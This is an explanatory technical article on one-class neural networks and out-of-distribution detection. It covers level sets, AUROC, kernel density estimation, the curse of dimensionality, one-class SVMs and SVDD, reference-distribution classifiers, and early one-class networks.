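# One-class neural networks: learning where unlabelled data lie and detecting inputs from outside

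## What it means to recognise one class

One-class recognition, also called one-class classification, means learning from examples of a single class and then deciding whether a new input belongs to it. It suits problems where examples of the alternative are rare, expensive to collect or too varied to collect in full. An engineer can record a healthy gearbox for months and still have few recordings of a failing one, and the next failure may sound different from all of them. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) lists fraud detection, industrial fault detection and medical diagnosis among the applications. It adds that labelled anomalies, where any exist, are usually too few to cover all the ways an input can be abnormal.

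A detector could be trained only on images of the handwritten digit 3. The images could come from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. In use, the detector may receive any image, such as another 3, an 8, a letter or a photograph of a shoe. It should accept the 3s and flag the rest. An *in-class input* comes from the same distribution as the training data, and an *out-of-distribution (OOD) input* comes from a different one.

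### Why an ordinary classifier cannot do the job

A classifier trained on all ten digits could flag every image that it does not label as a 3, but training it requires labelled examples of the other nine digits, which the one-class problem does not supply. It could also label the shoe a 3, because it must assign every image to one of the ten digits. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls this the closed-set assumption. A classifier for cats and dogs, for example, works as if no other classes existed.

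The arithmetic of a neural network makes the difficulty concrete. A network is a chain of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, the *weights*, adds one more adjustable number, the *bias*, and usually passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Training changes the weights and biases in small steps so as to lower the *loss*, a number that measures how far the outputs lie from the desired ones. The outputs of the inner layers are the network's *features*. The last layer of a digit classifier produces ten numbers called logits, z₀ to z₉, and the *softmax* function converts them into probabilities:

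pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₉))

The ten results always add up to 1, so even when an image is unlike any digit, the formula divides all the probability among the digits and leaves none for "none of these". The exponential also magnifies small differences. If the logit for 3 is 3 and the other nine are 0, the probability of a 3 is 0.69. If that logit rises to 6, the probability becomes 0.98. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute much of classifiers' overconfidence to this effect. When they fed random noise to an MNIST classifier, the predicted digit received a probability of 91% on average.

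If the same kind of classifier is trained only on threes, its softmax has a single class and reduces to exp(z)/exp(z), which is 1 for every input. A network with one yes-or-no output has the same problem, because a constant "yes" gives the lowest possible loss on a training set of threes. Researchers use the term *collapse* for this failure, in which the network maps every input to the same output and so detects nothing.

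### Density, support and level set

A more promising approach is to learn where the threes lie. An image of 784 pixels is a point in a space with 784 coordinates, one for the brightness of each pixel. Threes fill part of that space, and the detector needs to learn the boundary of that part.

A *density* is a function that gives probability per unit of volume at each point. Adding it up over a region gives the probability of that region. Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1, and its value depends on the coordinates. A density of 2 per metre becomes 0.02 per centimetre when the same objects are measured in centimetres.

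The *support* of a distribution is the smallest closed region that holds all its probability. For many distributions, it is useless for detecting inputs from outside. The density of a Gaussian (the bell curve) gets very small far from the centre but never reaches zero, so its support is the whole line, or the whole space in higher dimensions. A detector that flagged only points outside the support would flag nothing, even though about 95% of the probability of a standard Gaussian lies between −1.96 and 1.96.

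So in practice one usually looks for a *level set*, the region where the density exceeds a chosen threshold. For the standard Gaussian, a threshold of about 0.058 gives the interval from −1.96 to 1.96. Ruff and colleagues define the level set for a given α as the smallest region with a probability of at least 1 − α. If α is 0.05, the region must contain at least 95% of the probability. If α is 0, the region is the support.

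The level set for a standard Gaussian is 3.92 long, whereas the region below 1.645, which also holds 95% of the distribution, is infinitely long. A smaller region leaves less room for OOD inputs to fall inside by chance. Choosing the smallest region works well if OOD inputs are spread evenly over the space, and Ruff and colleagues observe that several classical methods rely on this assumption without stating it. Eights, however, are not spread evenly, and many lie close to the threes.

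A level set can also have several pieces, or holes. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a training set of cats and dogs that lacks some breeds. Similarly, if nobody who contributed to the training images wrote threes with a flat top, flat-topped threes would fall in a hole. Because the training set defines the class, a detector that had learned its training distribution perfectly would flag them, even though any reader would call them threes.

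Nobody knows the true density of handwritten threes, so the detector has to work from a sample. The direct method estimates the density everywhere and then applies a threshold. Ruff and colleagues point out that this generally needs more examples than any other way of finding a level set, because knowing the full density amounts to knowing the level sets for every α. Methods such as the one-class support vector machine learn a single boundary instead.

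### Scores and thresholds

Most detectors return a number instead of a bare yes or no. This *anomaly score*, s(x), is higher for inputs that look less like the class. A threshold λ turns it into a decision:

- if s(x) ≥ λ, flag x as OOD;
- if s(x) < λ, accept x.

Some methods run the scale the other way, as Valdenegro-Toro warns, and changing the sign of their scores brings them into line.

The usual score for an input x under a density p is −log p(x). For the standard Gaussian it is 0.92 at the centre, 2.84 at 1.96 and 8.92 at 4. The logarithm changes the spacing of the scores but not their order, so flagging scores of 2.84 or more leaves the same 95% interval unflagged as before.

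Choosing the threshold λ requires no OOD examples. One can score a batch of held-out threes and set λ so that 5% of them score above it. The detector will then flag about 5% of future threes. This batch doesn't show how many eights or shoes the detector will catch.

The right α depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Ruff and colleagues recommend a larger α, and hence a tighter region, where missing an anomaly has serious consequences, as in medical diagnosis or fraud. A system that monitors a constant stream of data may need a smaller α, because at α = 0.05, 10,000 ordinary inputs a day produce about 500 false alarms. A tighter region also gives some protection when the training data are not clean. If a few eights are mixed in with the threes, they stretch the estimated region, and a larger α tends to exclude them.

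### AUROC and the false-alarm rate

Testing a detector requires labelled examples of both in-class and OOD inputs. The *detection rate* is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of in-class inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it, so a single pair of rates depends on the threshold as much as on the detector.

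The most common summary measure, *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher anomaly score than a random in-class input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose four images of the digit 3 score 1, 2, 3 and 7, and three OOD images score 4, 6 and 8. There are 4 × 3 = 12 ways to pair an image of a 3 with an OOD image.

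| OOD score | In-class scores below it | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 of 4 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 of 4 |
| 8 | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 4 of 4 |

The OOD image ranks higher in 10 of the 12 pairs, so AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair. AUROC is also the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls. The detection rate reaches 1/3 before the first false alarm, which comes from the three with a score of 7. It then rises to 1 while the false-alarm rate stays at 1/4, and remains at 1 as the threshold falls further. The area under the curve is 1/4 × 1/3 + 3/4 × 1, which is again 10/12.

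AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so changing the 8 to 800 would leave it at 0.83. It also doesn't depend on how common OOD inputs are, and Hendrycks and Gimpel caution that it is not ideal when one kind of input greatly outnumbers the other. For example, if 100 of 10,000 images were OOD, a detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would raise 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about five in six alarms would be wrong. For such cases, Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the curve of precision, the share of alarms that are correct, against the detection rate.

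Users who must catch nearly every OOD input often want the *false-alarm rate at a fixed detection rate*, commonly 95%, instead. In the small example, catching all three OOD images requires a threshold no higher than 4, which also flags the three with a score of 7. The false-alarm rate at full detection is therefore 25%.

Published false-positive rates depend on which inputs count as "positive". *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) treats in-class inputs as positive. Its false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95% is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of in-class inputs. On the toy scores, accepting all four threes also accepts the OOD images with scores of 4 and 6, which gives a false-positive rate of 67% instead of 25%. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

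### Detectors that rely on class labels

Much of the literature on OOD detection concerns a different starting point: a classifier already trained on several labelled classes. The baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed takes the highest softmax probability and flags the input if it is low. Their MNIST classifier, which had learned all ten digits, gave these results on images that were not digits:

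| Input | Mean probability of the predicted digit | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 86% | 0.96 |
| Typeface characters | 92% | 0.85 |
| Black-and-white photographs | 87% | 0.95 |
| Gaussian noise | 91% | 0.90 |
| Uniform noise | 83% | 0.99 |

The probabilities are far too high for images that show no digit, but they still rank images well because real digits tend to score even higher. A probability can therefore be a useful anomaly score even when it is worthless as a measure of confidence. Individual errors can still be severe when the overall ranking is good. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on MNIST and tested it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, using the spread of the predicted probabilities as the score. The AUROC was 0.97, but some clothing images still received very low uncertainty.

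In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that it is a mistake to detect outside inputs using a classifier's features or uncertainty. A classifier learns features that separate its training classes, and these may not separate those classes from anything else. They trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by how far their features lay from those of the training classes. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance. The network could tell cats from trucks without learning features that tell cats from dogs, so the features of cats and dogs overlapped. Methods based on uncertainty can also flag inputs that aren't from outside, because a classifier may be uncertain about a digit that looks halfway between a 3 and an 8.

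The two sets of results are compatible. Noise and photographs differ from digits in so many ways that almost any feature will respond to some of them, while dogs differ from cats in ways that training did not require the network to learn. Li and colleagues' argument does show that a high AUROC on one kind of OOD input is weak evidence of how well a network will detect another.

A one-class detector is at a disadvantage because it has no labels to learn from. A network trained to tell a 3 from an 8 has to represent whether the loops are closed on the left, but a network trained only on 3s does not have to. It is therefore unfair to compare the scores of a detector trained on a single unlabelled class with those of one that used ten labelled classes.

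### Novelty, anomaly and outlier detection

The same problem goes by several names, and Salehi, Mirzaei and Hendrycks (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, complain that researchers have studied its versions separately despite the ideas they share. Yang and colleagues sort the tasks by what the training data contain and by whether the system must also name the known classes. Their examples make the differences plain:

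| Task | Data | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|
| One-class novelty detection | One digit | Flag the other nine |
| Multi-class novelty detection | Six digits | Flag the other four |
| Open-set recognition | Six labelled digits | Flag the other four and name the six |
| OOD detection, in its usual form | A labelled dataset of photographs | Flag images from other datasets and name the known classes |
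| Outlier detection | One digit with a few others mixed in | Find the strays in that same collection |

One-class recognition matches the first row, and Perera, Oza and Patel (2021), in *One-Class Classification*, treat the two as one problem. Anomaly detection covers both this task and the search for defects in an object of the right class, such as a cut in a carpet. The boundary with OOD detection is also loose. Yang and colleagues make an exception for density-based OOD detectors, which do not need class labels.

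Some authors distinguish anomalies, outliers and novelties by where the odd input comes from. Ruff and colleagues use the class of cats as an example: a dog is an anomaly, a cat of a rare breed is an outlier, and a cat of a newly created breed is a novelty. They then drop the distinction because the methods for finding all three are essentially the same. It still matters when judging results. A badly smudged three belongs to the class but lies in a region of low density. A detector that accepts 95% of the threes will probably flag it, which counts as a false alarm in the test.

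### Features without labels

Raw pixels are a poor space for drawing the boundary. Ruff and colleagues note that a white cat can be closer, pixel by pixel, to a white dog than to other cats. Perera and colleagues say that good features should be compact, so that images of one class lie close together, and descriptive, so that images of different classes lie apart. We can check whether features are compact using a training set of threes, but we can't check whether they are descriptive because the set contains no other class.

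An *autoencoder* is a network that learns features without any labels, by copying its input. One half, the encoder, compresses the image into a short list of numbers, perhaps 32 in place of 784. The other half, the decoder, rebuilds the image from that list. The loss is the squared difference between the original and the copy:

loss = ‖x − decoder(encoder(x))‖²

The narrow middle, or bottleneck, prevents the network from passing every pixel through, so it has to use regularities in the training images. After the network has been trained on threes, the same squared difference can serve as an anomaly score if the network copies other images badly. The loss doesn't ensure this, because it only measures how well the network copies threes. A network that has learned to copy strokes in general may reproduce an 8 just as well.

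## Estimating a density or only its support, 1956 to 2006

An autoencoder trained on threes incurs no penalty for also copying an 8 well. A density estimate is more constrained because it must total 1 over the whole space, so probability placed around the threes is unavailable elsewhere. Statisticians knew how to estimate densities from samples decades before anyone applied neural networks to the problem, and they also worked out how many examples this takes. That number grows so quickly with the number of coordinates that several researchers proposed estimating only the region the data occupy.

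### Kernel density estimation

Estimating a density is easy if we assume its shape. If the data are Gaussian, only their mean and spread are unknown, and a modest sample is enough to estimate both. But nobody has a formula for the shape of the cloud of threes. Silverman's *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis* (1986) traces estimators that need no such formula to work by Fix and Hodges in 1951. Murray Rosenblatt described the most widely studied of them, the kernel estimator, in 1956. Emanuel Parzen developed its theory in 1962, and many authors call it the Parzen window estimator.

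For training points x₁ to xₙ in d dimensions, the estimate at a point x is

p̂(x) = (1/n) × Σᵢ (1/hᵈ) × K((x − xᵢ)/h)

The kernel K is a bump that integrates to 1, usually a Gaussian. Each training point has a copy centred on it, and the density estimate at x is the average height of the copies there. The *bandwidth* h sets the width of the bumps. Dividing by hᵈ makes wider bumps lower, so each still contributes 1/n of the total probability.

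The bandwidth matters much more than the exact shape of the bump. With three training points on a line, at 0, 1 and 4, Gaussian bumps give these estimates in the middle of each gap:

| Bandwidth | Estimate at 0.5 | Estimate at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00001 | practically 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.323 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.143 | 0.131 |

A detector with a bandwidth of 0.1 would probably flag an input at 0.5, even though that point lies between two close neighbours. With a bandwidth of 2, it could hardly distinguish the wide gap from the narrow one.

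Sometimes no single bandwidth suits all of the data. Silverman estimated the density of the lengths of 86 spells of psychiatric treatment, which ranged from 1 to 737 days. A bandwidth of 20 days left spurious noise among the few long spells. A bandwidth of 60 days still left a bump there and made the main peak too wide. This is a problem for anomaly detection, because the threshold usually falls where the data are sparse.

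The lecture notes *Kernel Density Estimation* split the error into two parts. Let b stand for the smoothness of the true density, where b = 2 means roughly that its second derivatives are bounded. Averaging over a bump flattens peaks and fills valleys, which causes a systematic error of at most a constant times hᵇ. The random error depends on how many training points fall under the bump, a number proportional to n × hᵈ. Together they give

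expected squared error ≤ C₁ × h²ᵇ + C₂ / (n × hᵈ)

A wider bump increases the first term and reduces the second. Shrinking h in proportion to n^(−1/(2b+d)) as the sample grows gives the best balance. The squared error then falls in proportion to n^(−2b/(2b+d)).

### The curse of dimensionality

The dimension d is in the denominator of that exponent, so the error falls more slowly when there are more coordinates. The same notes prove that no method can beat this rate on every density of smoothness b. The proof starts with a uniform density on a cube, cuts the cube into small cells and adds either a faint ripple or its mirror image to each cell. The ripples are so faint that n points can't reliably show which version a cell contains, so any estimator will get a fixed share of the cells wrong on average. Chen (2017), in *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances*, likewise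 notes that only an assumption of extra smoothness can improve the rate for b = 2.

Younes (2024), in *Introduction to Machine Learning*, turns the rate into a sample size. To reach a squared error of ε, n must grow like (1/ε)^(1+d/(2b)). Halving the error therefore takes 2^(1+d/(2b)) times as much data. For b = 2 the factors are:

| Data | Dimensions | Factor for halving the squared error |
|---|---|---|
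| One measurement | 1 | 2.4 |
| Ten measurements | 10 | 11 |
| MNIST image | 784 | 2^197 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 2^769 |

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. It has 5,000 training images per class, whereas 2^769 has 232 digits. Smoother densities are easier to estimate, but b would have to be 1,536 to reduce the factor for CIFAR-10 to 4.

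These factors describe how quickly the error falls, but not how large it is to begin with. Silverman calculated the sample sizes needed in a favourable case, estimating a standard Gaussian density at its peak with a Gaussian kernel and the best possible bandwidth. He required the mean squared error to stay below a tenth of the squared true value, which still allows a typical error of about 32%.

| Dimensions | Points needed |
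|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 3 | 67 |
| 4 | 223 |
| 5 | 768 |
| 6 | 2,790 |
| 7 | 10,700 |
| 8 | 43,700 |
| 9 | 187,000 |
| 10 | 842,000 |

This is because high-dimensional data have few points near any given place, even near the peak. In one dimension, 68% of a standard Gaussian lies within 1 of the centre. In ten dimensions the share is 0.017%, so only about 145 of the 842,000 points lie that close.

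Other criteria give similar growth in the number of points needed. Nagler and Czado (2015), in *Evading the Curse of Dimensionality in Nonparametric Density Estimation*, cite a calculation that it takes more than a million points in ten dimensions to match the accuracy of 50 points in one. In the course notes *The curse of dimensionality*, 100 points in one dimension correspond to about 63,000 in eight, if one ignores the constants in the error formula.

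These results concern the worst density in a broad class, and the density of threes might be easier to estimate. Nagler and Czado point out that the only way around the curse of dimensionality is to find narrower classes whose best rate doesn't depend on d. If all coordinates were independent, for instance, one could estimate each coordinate's density separately and multiply the results. Pixels are far from independent, because a stroke makes neighbouring pixels bright together. A product of separate pixel densities would give a good score to a speckled image that took each pixel from a different three.

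The kernel estimator does little better when the density is easy to estimate. Younes notes that it converges slowly for almost any density, which makes it a poor choice in high dimensions. Biroli and Mézard (2024), in *Kernel Density Estimators in Large Dimensions*, analyse the case where the sample size and the dimension grow together. At small bandwidths, a handful of the nearest training points contribute nearly the whole estimate, so the score is little more than a measure of distance to the nearest neighbours.

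### The one-class support vector machine

Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, advised against solving a more general problem than the one at hand. A detector needs only a single boundary, so by this advice it should not estimate the density everywhere. Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues followed this principle when they built the one-class support vector machine (SVM) in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* (1999). In 1963, Vapnik and Lerner had already proposed separating unlabelled points from the origin with a plane, but their version allowed only flat boundaries and no outliers, and the idea went unused for more than three decades.

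The newer method first maps each input x to a point Φ(x) in another space, usually with many more dimensions. It needs only the dot products between these points, which a kernel function k(x, y) = Φ(x)·Φ(y) gives directly, without computing the points' coordinates. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/c), which equals 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 as they move apart. The width c sets how quickly it falls.

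The method then looks for a plane, w·Φ(x) = ρ, with most of the data on one side and the origin on the other:

minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/(νn)) × Σᵢ ξᵢ − ρ

subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The plane lies at a distance of ρ/‖w‖ from the origin, so a larger ρ or a smaller ‖w‖ moves it away from the origin, towards the data. Each ξᵢ measures how far a training point falls short of the plane and is zero for points on the accepted side. The parameter ν (nu), between 0 and 1, sets how heavily these shortfalls are penalised.

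The origin takes the place of the missing second class. With a Gaussian kernel, every Φ(x) has length 1 and all the dot products are positive, so the mapped points lie on one part of a sphere and a plane can always separate them from the origin. An input far from all the training data has a kernel value near 0 with every training point, so w·Φ(x) is also near 0, its value at the origin, and the detector flags the input.

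With other kernels, the origin can be a bad substitute for outliers. If k is the ordinary dot product of the pixel values, the origin is the all-black image, so the plane separates white-on-black threes from that image. An all-white image then gets a higher value than any of the threes.

Solving the problem gives a weight uᵢ for each training point, and the detector accepts x when

Σᵢ uᵢ × k(xᵢ, x) ≥ ρ

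The weights are never negative, add up to 1 and cannot exceed 1/(νn). Training points with a weight above zero are the *support vectors*, and the detector can discard the rest.

The cap on the weights explains what ν controls. With 1,000 training points and ν = 0.05, no weight can exceed 0.02. Every training point on the wrong side of the plane gets the full 0.02, and the weights sum to 1, so there can be at most 50 such points. At least 50 points must have some weight, because fewer could not reach a sum of 1. So ν is an upper limit on the fraction of training outliers and a lower limit on the fraction of support vectors. Schölkopf and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, both fractions approach ν as the sample grows. ν plays much the same role as α does for a level set, and it does not limit how many OOD inputs the detector accepts.

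As ν approaches 1, the cap forces all the weights to be equal. The sum is then a kernel density estimate, up to a constant factor, to which the detector applies a threshold. At smaller values of ν, the bumps in the sum have unequal weights and are usually fewer. The method avoids having to estimate the density accurately, but it still needs a good bandwidth. In a two-dimensional example by Schölkopf and colleagues, a few stray points had almost no influence at ν = 0.5 and c = 0.5. Reducing c to 0.1 made the detector treat them as meaningful data.

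Their test on real data used 2,007 handwritten digits of 16 by 16 pixels from the US Postal Service. They trained on all the digits at once with ν set to 5% and looked at the 20 worst outliers, most of which were atypical or mislabelled. The inputs included the digit labels, since a mislabelled digit would otherwise look normal. The result is useful for cleaning a dataset, but this test did not measure how often the method detects an unfamiliar class.

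### Support vector data description

In the same year David Tax and Robert Duin proposed *support vector data description* (SVDD), which encloses the data in a ball instead of cutting them off with a plane. With centre a and radius R, the problem is to

minimise R² + C × Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to ‖Φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

SVDD favours a small ball, and C sets the penalty for leaving training points outside it. It doesn't need the origin to act as a second class. If Φ leaves the inputs unchanged, SVDD draws an ordinary sphere around the threes in pixel space, whereas the one-class SVM draws a flat plane.

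The two methods coincide when k(x, x) is the same for every input. Expanding the squared distance shows why:

‖Φ(x) − a‖² = k(x, x) − 2 a·Φ(x) + ‖a‖²

If the first term is constant, only a·Φ(x) varies between inputs, so limiting the distance is the same as requiring Φ(x) to lie on one side of a plane. Setting C = 1/(νn) then gives both methods the same weights and the same boundary. The Gaussian kernel meets the condition because k(x, x) is always 1. All the mapped points therefore lie on a sphere, and a ball and a plane can cut the same cap from it. Deep SVDD, introduced in 2018, also gathers the data around a centre but trains a neural network to provide Φ.

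### Whether the support is easier to find

Schölkopf and colleagues argue that density estimation is harder than their task in several respects. A density may not exist, for example when the data lie on a surface with no volume. Its values also change with the choice of coordinates, whereas the probability of a region does not. They concede that many regions hold 95% of the probability. Their method chooses one that is small in the space defined by the kernel, so the answer depends on the kernel.

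Their guarantee bounds the probability of a false alarm, in which a new in-class input falls outside a slightly enlarged version of the region. A detector that accepts everything would satisfy any such bound because it never raises a false alarm. The false-alarm rate is also easy to measure in any number of dimensions. With 10,000 held-out threes and a true rate of 5%, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points, whether the images have two pixels or a million. Making the region tight is harder, and that difficulty does depend on the dimension.

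In 1980 Luc Devroye and Gary Wise, writing about the detection of abnormal behaviour, proposed a very simple estimator of the support, the union of balls of radius r centred on the training points. The detector accepts an input if its nearest training point is no more than r away. The union is also the region where a kernel density estimate with ball-shaped bumps is above zero.

The radius r must be small for the union to follow the support closely, but small balls leave holes unless there are many of them. A ball's volume in d dimensions is proportional to rᵈ, so covering a region of fixed volume takes a number of balls proportional to (1/r)ᵈ. With n points, r can therefore shrink no faster than n^(−1/d), even if the points are perfectly placed. Random points leave some larger gaps, which add a logarithmic factor. The usual rate is then about (log n / n)^(1/d) for a density that stays above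 some positive level throughout its support.

Ignoring the logarithm, halving the radius takes 2ᵈ times as much data, which is 1,024 times as much in ten dimensions and 2³⁰⁷² times as much for CIFAR-10 images. These factors are not directly comparable with the smaller ones for the density, because the radius is a distance and the density's error is a squared difference in height. In both cases, the required sample size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

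A better estimator can exploit a smooth boundary. Korostelev and Tsybakov showed in the 1990s that the best possible rate for the misjudged volume is n^(−γ/(γ+d−1)) for supports with a sharp edge and a boundary of smoothness γ. With γ = 1 this is again n^(−1/d). With γ = 2, halving the misjudged volume in ten dimensions takes about 45 times as much data. Vapnik's advice therefore avoids unnecessary work, but the amount of data needed still grows exponentially with dimension. A one-class SVM can succeed on a small sample only if its kernel suits the data, because finding an arbitrary support from so few points is impossible.

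### Data that occupy few dimensions

An MNIST image has 784 coordinates, but handwritten threes vary in fewer independent ways, such as slant, stroke thickness and the size of each loop. If 12 such quantities determined the whole image, the threes would lie on a curved 12-dimensional surface inside the 784-dimensional space, and their *intrinsic dimension* would be 12.

On such a surface, the number of balls needed grows like (1/r)^12 instead of (1/r)^784, so halving the radius takes 4,096 times as much data rather than 2^784 times as much. The union-of-balls detector gets this benefit without being given the intrinsic dimension, because it uses only distances to training points.

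The threes have no ordinary density, because a 12-dimensional surface has no volume in 784 dimensions. A kernel estimate on the surface grows without limit as the bandwidth shrinks and the sample grows. The support and the distance to it still exist, which is the strongest case for estimating a support instead of a density. Real images usually contain some noise, which gives the surface a thickness. If r is smaller than that thickness, the balls have to fill all 784 dimensions again.

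The benefit varies across OOD inputs. Static or a photograph of a shoe lies far from the surface, so even large balls exclude it. An eight with a nearly open left side may lie just beyond the edge of the surface. To exclude that eight without flagging unusual threes, the balls must be small, which requires many training images near that edge.

### Classification against a reference distribution

An ordinary two-class classifier can also produce a level set if something takes the place of the second class. People had long generated artificial examples for this purpose as a rule of thumb. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel showed exactly what such a classifier learns in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (2005), after publishing a shorter version of the result as *Density Level Detection is Classification* (2004).

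Let p be the unknown density of the in-class data and g the density of a known *reference distribution*, such as a uniform one. Build a training set in which a fraction q of the examples are in-class data and the rest are draws from g. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an example at x came from the data is

P(in-class | x) = q p(x) / (q p(x) + (1 − q) g(x))

The best possible classifier accepts x when this exceeds one half. That happens when q p(x) is greater than (1 − q) g(x), or

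p(x)/g(x) > (1 − q)/q

So the classifier recovers a level set of the density ratio p/g without estimating either density. Setting q = 1/(1 + t), or weighting the two kinds of error accordingly, gives the level t.

For the standard Gaussian and a reference uniform between −5 and 5, g is 0.1 over that range. The density threshold for the interval from −1.96 to 1.96 is 0.058. Dividing it by g gives t = 0.58, so q is about 0.63. The ideal classifier then assigns an in-class probability of 0.87 at the centre, 0.5 at ±1.96 and 0.07 at ±3, so a cutoff of 0.5 gives the same interval as before.

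The reduction also makes it possible to compare detectors without OOD examples. Steinwart and colleagues use the weighted classification error

risk = (false-alarm rate + t × accepted share of the reference) / (1 + t)

Held-out data give the first rate, and fresh draws from g give the second. In the Gaussian example, the correct interval has a risk of 0.18, compared with 0.37 for accepting everything and 0.63 for flagging everything. A sequence of detectors provably approaches the lowest possible risk if and only if the accepted region approaches the true level set.

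How accurately a detector with a small excess risk recovers the region depends on the density near the threshold. If p/g drops sharply there, the misjudged share of the reference is at most proportional to the excess risk. If p/g crosses the threshold at a moderate slope, the bound is typically proportional to the square root of the excess risk. Here a level set is easier to estimate than a density, because the detector can be wrong about the density's height wherever the density is clearly above or below the threshold.

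The accepted region then depends on the reference. Suppose the in-class data are a standard Gaussian and g is another Gaussian of the same width centred at 3. With t = 1, the ideal classifier accepts everything below 1.5. It separates the two groups as well as possible, but it also accepts an input at −100. A uniform reference would avoid this mistake because it covers the whole range.

A uniform reference has a different drawback in high dimensions. A region that covers half the range of each of 784 pixels occupies only about one part in 10^236 of the space, so uniform draws will almost never land in it. These draws look like static, and a classifier can separate threes from static without learning how threes differ from eights. Steinwart and colleagues prove that their support vector machine finds the right level set as the sample grows without limit, but that result doesn't help with a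 sample of realistic size. They also warn that drawing artificial examples in some other way may lead to poor results.

They compared their classifier with three other methods on two artificial ten-dimensional datasets and on 11,664 hourly records of a computer's network traffic, each containing 12 measurements. They used a uniform reference for all three datasets.

| Method | Artificial data | Network traffic |
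|---|---|---|
| Single Gaussian | Among the best when the data had one peak | Much worse than the leaders |
| Mixture of Gaussians | Among the best on both datasets | Among the best |
| Classifier against the reference | Usually next best | Among the best |
| One-class SVM | Clearly worst of the four at low thresholds | Much worse than the leaders |

Steinwart and colleagues also tried kernel density estimation but left it out of the plots because it did substantially worse than the other methods every time. The artificial data were nearly Gaussian by design, which favoured the Gaussian models. The comparison also disadvantaged the one-class SVM, as they acknowledge, because the measure of success used a reference distribution that this method doesn't have. Still, the mixture of Gaussians estimates a full density and beat the one-class SVM, which is designed to avoid that task, so a suitable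 assumption about the shape of the data helped more in this comparison than avoiding density estimation did.

In 2006 Régis Vert and Jean-Philippe Vert proved that the one-class SVM also converges to a level set of the density, provided it uses a Gaussian kernel whose width shrinks suitably as the sample grows.

### Density estimators for tables in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on tabular data replaces the hand-chosen assumption with a learned one. In *In-Context Density Estimation for Tabular Data*, Marszałek, Tabor and Śmieja (2026) trained a single neural network, ICED, on a stream of synthetic tables. They generated the tables from mixtures of Gaussians and of heavier-tailed distributions, often applying invertible transformations, so they could calculate the true log-density at every point. Given a new table and some query points, ICED estimates each point's log-density, up to a constant,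 without further training. Anomaly scores only need to rank the points, so the unknown constant does not matter.

Marszałek and colleagues tested ICED on ADBench, a collection of datasets for anomaly detection. In one test the table contained only in-class rows, and in the other it also contained some unlabelled anomalies. TabICL, a network from 2025 pretrained to predict one column of a table from others, served as a density estimator by predicting the columns one after another. The average AUROCs include:

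| Method | Clean table | Table with anomalies mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL | 0.892 | 0.731 |
| ICED | 0.883 | 0.767 |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 0.879 | 0.659 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.871 | 0.700 |

ICED came third of 26 methods in both tests. On clean tables, which match the one-class problem, it was only 0.012 ahead of nearest neighbours, a close relative of the 1980 union of balls. Its lead was larger on contaminated tables, where the mixture of Gaussians partly fitted the anomalies.

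These results do not change the theoretical limits. The limits apply to methods that must work for every density of a given smoothness, while ICED relies on new tables resembling its synthetic ones, and Marszałek and colleagues offer no formal guarantee that they will. Even on new tables from the same synthetic source, the estimates are rough. On Gaussian mixtures, ICED put 78% of pairs of points in the right order of density, compared with 74% for kernel density estimation and 50% for guessing. Its training tables had 2 to 50 columns, far fewer than the 784 coordinates of an MNIST image.

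## The first one-class neural networks, 1993 to 2017

Engineers tried neural networks on one-class problems several years before the one-class SVM appeared, and soon had trouble with the shape of the accepted region. In 1989, Moya reported in *One-class generalization in second-order backpropagation networks for image classification* that a network trained on images of vehicles could recognise them from new angles but was incapable of one-class generalisation. Moya then tried second-order inputs, which are products of pairs of pixel values. A single unit with only x₁ and x₂ as inputs can draw only a straight line, but adding the squares x₁² and x₂² lets it draw a circle.

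In 1993, Moya and colleagues gave the problem a general form in *One-class classifier networks for target recognition applications*, which introduced the term one-class classification. They argued that many networks fail at the task because their decision boundaries are open, so the accepted region extends to infinity in some direction. Using radar images of targets, they compared three networks that match each input against stored prototypes. The best was ART-2A, a version of Stephen Grossberg and Gail Carpenter's adaptive resonance theory. It made no errors in recognising new views of a target, telling targets apart or rejecting non-targets. Its performance depended on vigilance, the setting for how closely an input must match a prototype, and on the number of passes through the training set.

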